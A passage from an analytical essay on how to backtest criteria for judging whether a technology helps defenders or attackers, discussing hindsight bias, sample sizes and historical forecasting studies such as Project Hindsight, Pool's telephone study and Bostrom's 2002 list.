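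In Maher's best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and says the next will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because luck can't plausibly explain 99 correct predictions, so that person must have some reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The second person's advantage then mostly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern.

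Lange's version suggests that an old criterion can be credible, even if the people who proposed it knew the history, when readers can check the reason behind it. Garfinkel and Dafoe, for example, expect defense to gain from investment because a defender with enough resources can cover every way in. Readers can check that reasoning without knowing when they thought of it. A set of weights with no reason behind it is more like the apparently random tosses, so readers need to know whether the person who chose the weights had already seen the results.

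A case is better evidence for a criterion if it wasn't used to develop that criterion. Mercury's orbit was known to deviate from Newton's predictions long before Einstein published general relativity, but many philosophers count it as a prediction of his theory because he didn't use it to build the theory. Bostrom's 2002 paper named antibacterial drugs among the technologies to promote, so a hit on antibiotics is weak support for criteria that grew out of his idea. Satellite imagery seems the least likely of the four cases to have shaped the criteria, and the sheet's results for it were a hit, a miss and a tie. Checking which cases an author mentioned is only a rough guide, since a case can influence an author who doesn't mention it.

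Accommodation, which means designing a hypothesis to fit existing data, can also have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that nobody can have faked or adjusted the existing data to help the hypothesis. Data collected after the hypothesis is proposed carry that risk. In a backtest, outcome labels involve a lot of judgment, so a tester who assigns them after adopting a criterion may lean toward labels that suit it. Labels from historians who had never heard of the criterion would avoid this. Dellsén regards the advantages of accommodation and prediction as compatible, and a tester can get some of both by fixing the criterion first and having somebody else supply the labels.

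### How hindsight weakens success and strengthens failure

Bayes' rule combines a backtest result with what a reader believed beforehand by multiplying the prior odds that a criterion works by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the result if the criterion works, divided by its probability if the criterion doesn't.

Suppose that a good criterion is right 80 percent of the time and a useless one 50 percent. If a criterion is right in all four cases, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.5)⁴, or about 6.6. A reader who had given the criterion a 25 percent chance of being good would now give it 69 percent.

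Now suppose that raters know how the technologies turned out, and that this raises a good criterion's score to 90 percent and a useless one's to 70 percent. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the effect of hindsight on such criteria. The ratio falls to (0.9 / 0.7)⁴, or about 2.7, and the same reader ends up at 48 percent. If hindsight made every criterion score 100 percent, four hits would not change the reader's opinion.

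| Result | Likelihood ratio without hindsight | Likelihood ratio with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hits | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 hits, 1 miss | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 hits, 2 misses | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 hit, 3 misses | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A ratio below 1 counts against the criterion. When the rater already knows the answer, a single miss outweighs three hits, because a criterion that fails even then must be doing badly. Backtests on famous cases can therefore expose a bad criterion, even though they are poor at confirming a good one.

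Howson's objection to Giere supports the same reply. Once a criterion's wording is fixed, whether it fits a known fact doesn't depend on what its author had in mind.

The failure does have to be clear. People and firms facing eavesdropping have the same answers on the sheet as those facing ransom demands, but the opposite outcome label. No choice of weights can classify both correctly, so the scoring did not cause this miss. The cause could be the evidence file, which left out Young and Yung's paper on ransomware.

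Mayo discusses a comparable excuse from the history of physics. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction about how much the sun's gravity bends light. One set of images appeared to contradict him, and the astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks this was legitimate, but another philosopher, Robert Hudson, argues there were reasons at the time to doubt the explanation. A tester has fairly good grounds for excusing the ransomware miss, because the paper was already public. An excuse that relied on an unidentified missing document would be much weaker.

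Another way to rescue a criterion after a miss is to rewrite it. Chemists once thought that burning substances released a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, a few proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Karl Popper objected to rescues that can't be tested on anything except the problem they were invented to solve. A new question about ransom would meet his standard if a tester could also apply it to technologies unrelated to ransom.

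Correcting for the number of rules tried doesn't remove hindsight. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, a preprint about trading strategies proposed by language models, tested this by deliberately including a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35, far higher than real investors achieve, and passed both tests for overfitting. Those tests check whether a result might be the luckiest of many tries, so they can miss a strategy that succeeds because it uses future prices. A log of the rules tried therefore can't replace raters who don't know the outcomes.

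### How many cases would be enough

Researchers often accept a test that has a 5 percent chance of passing a bad criterion and a 20 percent chance of failing a good one. By that standard, 18 cases are enough to distinguish a criterion that is right 80 percent of the time from a coin toss. If a criterion must get at least 13 cases right to pass, a coin toss would pass 4.8 percent of the time and the good criterion 87 percent of the time.

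A more realistic baseline is the lazy rule, which always predicts that a technology will help defenders. If 70 percent of technologies do, the rule is right 70 percent of the time. Showing that a criterion with 80 percent accuracy beats this rule takes about 120 cases, of which the criterion must get about 93 right. If 75 percent of technologies help defenders, it takes about 440 cases.

These figures are for independent cases that each produce a prediction. If one case in four gives a tie or "no verdict", a tester needs 24 cases to get 18 predictions. Related cases also count for less. Suppose the 18 cases come in six families of three, such as three kinds of encryption, and hits and misses within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 18 would be worth about as much as nine independent cases.

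Gencay similarly finds that confirming a moderate advantage in investing takes decades of new data or a much wider range of investments. He also finds that a strategy specified in advance has to meet a much lower standard of evidence than the best result of a broad search. Someone testing defensive criteria can't get new cases any sooner, but can fix one rule beforehand and apply it to many more technologies.

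Fewer cases are needed if the set has equal numbers of technologies that helped defenders and technologies that helped attackers. The lazy rule then gets only 50 percent, so 18 cases are enough again. But a balanced set exaggerates how often the criterion is right when it warns that a technology helps attackers. Suppose a criterion correctly identifies 80 percent of each kind. In a balanced set, 80 percent of its warnings will be correct. If only a quarter of ordinary technologies help attackers, out of every 100 it will correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag 15, so only 57 percent of its warnings will be correct.

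## What earlier retrospective tests of technology judgments found

Researchers have already tested other kinds of judgment about technology against history. Some checked whether the weapons forecasters expected had arrived. Others examined what people had thought the telephone would do to society, which is closer to judging whom a technology helps.

### Military forecasts for the year 2020

The closest precedent is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army planning project, a book by a defense analyst and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They thought a 1992 report by Andrew Krepinevich was prescient but left it out because it gave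 no date for its forecasts.

They took 81 statements from these sources, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They dropped anything too vague to check and anything about nuclear, chemical or biological warfare. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be available if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available by 2020". This made the statements easier to score, but a writer who thought a device had a 60 percent chance got the same credit or blame as one who was certain.

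Ten senior Army scientists independently scored the statements, each choosing the ones in their own field, which produced 637 scores. They counted a technology as having arrived if it had passed its tests, if someone was selling it, or if a military was using it, even experimentally. They could give partial credit. When scorers disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer and gave extra weight to the scorers who knew the field best.

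Scientists could find it hard to judge even whether a forecast technology existed. One forecast was that a "combat air platform" would use tilting rotors. The Osprey, a tilt-rotor military transport, was already in service, but six of the seven scientists who scored the statement gave it half credit and one gave it none. They may have disagreed about whether a transport is a combat platform.

| Measure of accuracy | Result |
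|---|---|
| Average score | 0.76 |
| Statements at least half right | 66 of 81 (81 percent) |
| Statements that named a research area that was still active and had advanced | 72 of 81 (89 percent) |

The last measure is lenient, because a forecast can pass even if nobody has built the device. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. The two studies' success rates may differ partly because they scored forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the error in its date was at most 30 percent of the forecast's length. A 1996 forecast for 2020 would be correct only if the technology arrived between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, Fye and colleagues would record a miss, but Kott and Perconti would record a hit.

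Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were right. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

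These scores have no baseline, so nobody knows how a simple rule such as "everything that engineers are already working on will exist by 2020" would have scored on the same list. Some forecasts were easy, such as the 1991 prediction that armies would use drones as scouts, which the US military did in the Gulf War that same year. Others could not all be right. One forecaster wrote that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected combat aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft.

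The study also didn't count technologies that arrived unpredicted, which Kott and Perconti regard as just as serious an error. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes that wireless telephony succeeded more than even some of its inventors and promoters expected.

Only three of the 81 statements concern protection, and none is about whether attackers or defenders would gain. One correct forecast was that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. Both armies in Ukraine now use armed drones on a huge scale, and analysts still disagree about whether they favor attackers or defenders. The five sources also contained forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020, which might have been more useful for a backtest of defensive criteria. Kott and Perconti found many of these exceptionally prescient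 but left them out of the study.

### The cable and the telephone

Forecasts of a technology's effects seem to do worse than forecasts of its arrival. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) describes the historian Jill Lepore's reading of a set of 1968 forecasts. She concluded that most of the predicted machines had been invented, but that most had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted a network that would carry pictures and text and let people operate distant computers, but added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

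Pierce would get a hit under Kott and Perconti's rule but "no verdict" on most of the six-question sheet. Lepore gave an overall judgment, which can't be compared directly with Kott and Perconti's 0.76, but it suggests that success at predicting which machines will exist is weak evidence of success at predicting whom they will help.

In the 1970s, American policy researchers tried to study such effects more systematically, and called the work technology assessment. Joe Coates defined it in 1976 as the study of how a new or modified technology may affect society, with an emphasis on "unintended, indirect, or delayed" consequences. Some researchers practiced on old technologies whose consequences had already happened. The International Association for Impact Assessment notes that cause and effect are hard to establish in complex systems like these, even in retrospect. It cites the historian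 Joel Tarr's view in 1977 that predicting the full effects of a technological change is nearly impossible.

*A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) spends 264 pages on one project, the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The later history of undersea cables shows why one case can need so much space. The 1866 cable reduced the time for a message to cross the ocean from more than a week to minutes, which helped governments and merchants on both sides. In August 1914, hours after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's cables. German diplomats had to use other routes, and in 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram helped bring the Americans into the war.

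A tester judging undersea cables for the German government would therefore probably give them opposite labels in 1900 and 1917. A careful reader in 1866 could have foreseen part of this, because whoever controls a cable can cut it or read what passes through it. The answer to question 3, whether the technology protects people without a central authority, is therefore no.

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, led a similar study of the telephone, published as *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He and his colleagues collected predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's effects, then asked which had been accurate and why.

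One of the forecasts was that the telephone would defeat crime. Pool's group judged it unfavorably in hindsight and found that journalists and reformers had made it, while the telephone's developers and law enforcement experts had not. Newspapers would therefore contain much more support for the telephone as a defensive technology than company and police records would. A tester who collects both should record who made each claim and what they knew about crime.

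Alexander Graham Bell made better forecasts. In an 1878 letter to the organizers of a British telephone company, he described wires running from homes and shops to a central office that could connect any two of them. But Bell and his successors were also in a position to make their forecasts come true. Pool thought early expectations of cheap telephone service for everyone had become self-fulfilling. A critic pointed out that this had happened only in some countries. In the early 1980s, the United States and Sweden had more than 60 telephones per 100 people, while India, Brazil and Turkey had fewer than ten.

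Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for a backtest because the criteria are meant to influence funding. If a ministry judges a device defensive and pays to distribute it to householders before burglars can get it, the device may well help defenders. The backtest would then count the criterion as correct, even though the funding was partly responsible for the outcome.

Past technologies also had early uses that are now mostly forgotten. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to be a broadcasting medium. A telephone newspaper that started in Hungary in 1893 gained more than 6,000 subscribers, who could listen to news, concerts and reports from parliament. Radio ended most such services. A tester in 1893 who judged the telephone only as a way for two people to talk would have been right about its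 future but would have ignored good evidence from the time.

Pool did not think hindsight made his task easy. American Heritage quotes him as saying, "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". For example, it is hard to tell whether the telephone reduced crime, because it let victims call the police and let criminals arrange deals while cities, policing and incomes were also changing. This problem differs from hindsight bias because the tester may not know the outcome even a century later.

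Pool's group had to search for predictions decades after people made them. Elon University and the Pew research center on the internet started collecting predictions about the internet earlier in its life, in a database that ibiblio points to. A tester could use this database to build the 1995 evidence file for the internet, after checking how its compilers chose the entries.

### Tracing successful weapons backward

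In 1963, the US Defense Department began Project Hindsight, a study of which research had proved useful. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a night-vision scope and a transport aircraft. Most were upgrades of older systems. The teams identified what was new in each one and traced it to the ideas behind it, which they called events. They classified each event as science or technology and recorded who had funded it.

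Project Hindsight classified about 91 percent of the key research events behind U.S. weapons systems as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent came from science not directed toward a practical need. The result threatened the case for funding basic research, and the National Science Foundation, a major funder of such research, responded with its own study, TRACES. TRACES followed five innovations, including the oral contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and found that about 70 percent of the key events came from research with no particular application in mind.

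Project Hindsight and TRACES disagreed partly because they counted different things. Hindsight counted only events with an engineering application, which tended to leave out basic science, and mostly looked back no further than 1945. TRACES looked back much further, but its definition probably counted too much as undirected research, because scientists often have a general use in mind without aiming at a specific product. Each study's conclusion also suited the budget of the agency behind it. A journalist reported that officials at the National Science Foundation and elsewhere objected to a draft of the 1966 Hindsight report, and that the Defense Department then rewrote the passage on basic science. This is another reason to get outcome labels from people who have no stake in the criteria.

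Critics also objected that Project Hindsight gave every event equal weight. One of its few science events was the invention of the transistor, which changed nearly every later weapon but counted the same as a small improvement to a single missile. Simply counting hits in a backtest has the same flaw, because antibiotics count no more than seat belts.

A deeper problem is that the study included only systems that had been built, 20 in all, so it could not show how often each kind of research failed. Suppose an agency funds 950 engineering projects and 50 science projects, and 20 of them lead to useful weapons, 18 from engineering and two from science. A study of those 20 weapons would find that 90 percent came from engineering, but it would not show that 4 percent of the science projects succeeded, compared with about 2 percent of the engineering projects. The agency needs those success rates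 to decide what to fund next.

A tester would make the same mistake with the six-question sheet if they found that 90 percent of successful past defensive technologies got a yes on question 2 but didn't check how many failed ones also did.

Project Hindsight included a partial check on its findings about funding. From 1946 to 1963, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and the rest of the government spent about $6 billion. If all research had been equally likely to contribute to weapons, about 40 percent of the events should have come from outside the department. Defense money had paid for the great majority of them. The comparison was better than having no baseline, but it favored the department, because its researchers were trying to help build weapons and many of the others were not.

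The project took about 40 person-years, or two per system. At that rate, studying the 18 cases needed to distinguish a good criterion from chance would take 36 person-years, which would be expensive for a charity but affordable for a government.

### Scoring tools with fast feedback

Some judgments about technology come with much more data. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, published by an international association of computer security teams, estimates the chance that attackers will use a given software flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers can run a real backtest by fitting the system to one period and testing it on a later one. By the end of 2022, they had data on nearly 200,000 published flaws, and attackers had used about 6 percent of them.

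So few flaws are attacked that a rule that always predicts "no attack" would be right about 94 percent of the time. The developers therefore report what share of the attacked flaws the system flagged, and what share of the flagged flaws attackers went on to use. In results from 2023, both figures were roughly two-thirds. The system's outcome data is still incomplete because it includes only attacks that somebody detected.

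The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Influenza Risk Assessment Tool resembles the six-question sheet much more closely. Experts score a flu virus on ten factors, such as how well it spreads between animals and how much immunity people already have. The scores produce one rating for how likely the virus is to start spreading easily among people and another for how much harm it would do if it did. The agency had scored more than 20 viruses by 2025, and none of them had caused a pandemic.

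That record can't show whether the scores were right. One of the highest scores went to a strain of H7N9 bird flu that infected hundreds of people in China in 2016 and 2017. China then vaccinated its poultry against it, and human cases nearly stopped. The experts may have overestimated the danger, or the vaccination may have removed it. The agency says the tool is meant for setting vaccine and research priorities, not for predicting the next pandemic.

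Experts can also be badly wrong when they have plenty of chances to learn. According to AAI Foresight, a consulting firm, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years collecting 82,361 probability estimates on political and economic questions from 284 experts. Events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 percent of the time, and 25 percent of their "sure things" did not happen. Tetlock could measure this only because he had so many forecasts with clear outcomes.

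| Judgments | Cases | Wait for an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will attackers use this software flaw? | Nearly 200,000 | 30 days |
| Tetlock's political and economic forecasts | 82,361 | Usually years |
| Kott and Perconti's military forecasts | 81 | 20 to 29 years |
| Will this flu virus cause a pandemic? | More than 20 | No pandemic by 2025 |
| Will this technology help defenders? (the six-question sheet) | 4 | Decades |

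The software tool's task is also easier. Testers can check its predictions against whether attackers exploited a flaw, with no need to estimate what would have happened without the flaw. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a checklist could predict which side a new technology will favor. The tool might help with narrower questions inside a larger case, such as which of the internet's known weaknesses attackers would use first.

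### Bostrom's 2002 list as a set of predictions

In the 2002 paper that introduced differential technological development, Bostrom named several technologies worth promoting. These are some of the earliest judgments based on the concept, and a tester can check them as predictions 24 years later.

| Technology Bostrom wanted to promote | His reason | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics | Defense in biotechnology | Helped defenders against natural disease; contested for deliberate attacks |
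| Information technology | Makes people smarter and rules easier to enforce | Contested |
| Surveillance | The same | Contested |
| Intelligence augmentation, meaning ways to improve human thinking | The same | Too early to judge |
| Superintelligence | Helps reduce many other risks | Nobody has built it |

Only the medical technologies have a clear label. They were also the easiest to predict, because vaccines and antibiotics had already saved millions of lives by 2002.

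The label for surveillance depends on who the defender is. Surveillance might protect the public from a person building a biological weapon at home, but it also helps governments that persecute dissidents. Nielsen notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny, and he has considered whether someone could design a provably beneficial form, though he calls this speculative. The criteria also conflict on surveillance. It usually needs an authority to act on what it finds, so it gets a no on question 3, but Bostrom valued it partly because it would help authorities enforce regulations.

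People also disagree about whether intelligence augmentation is defensive. Brain-computer interfaces, for example, connect the brain directly to a machine. Nielsen has heard some people call them obviously defensive, because they might help people keep up with future AI, and others call them obviously offensive. Companies or governments could also use them to influence or dominate the people who wear them.

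Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually in any case. If superintelligence came first, it could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive self-copying nanobots and the defenses against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. Neither has arrived, so we can't yet use history to check whether he had the order right.

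A tester can still check the reasoning. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped the makers of nanobots more than the people defending against them. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period only if defenses speed up at least as much as attacks do. Bostrom's passage doesn't answer this objection, which is question 4 on the sheet.

Nielsen has gradually come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will be essential, and he hasn't settled on the opposite verdict. If it does prove essential, a verdict that looked sensible in 2002 and wrong in 2024 could look sensible again. A tester scoring the list also needs to record which hazard each technology was supposed to reduce, because worries such as the 2002 fear of nanobots can fade.

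Bostrom's doubt that bans can stop a technology with large commercial potential is a prediction too. Nielsen offers some kinds of nuclear technology as a plausible counterexample, because public opposition raised their cost until companies stopped pursuing them. He expects the reply that those technologies therefore had no large commercial potential, and says it misses the point because public opposition can change how commercially attractive a technology is. A fair test of Bostrom's prediction would require estimating a technology's commercial potential before the opposition begins.
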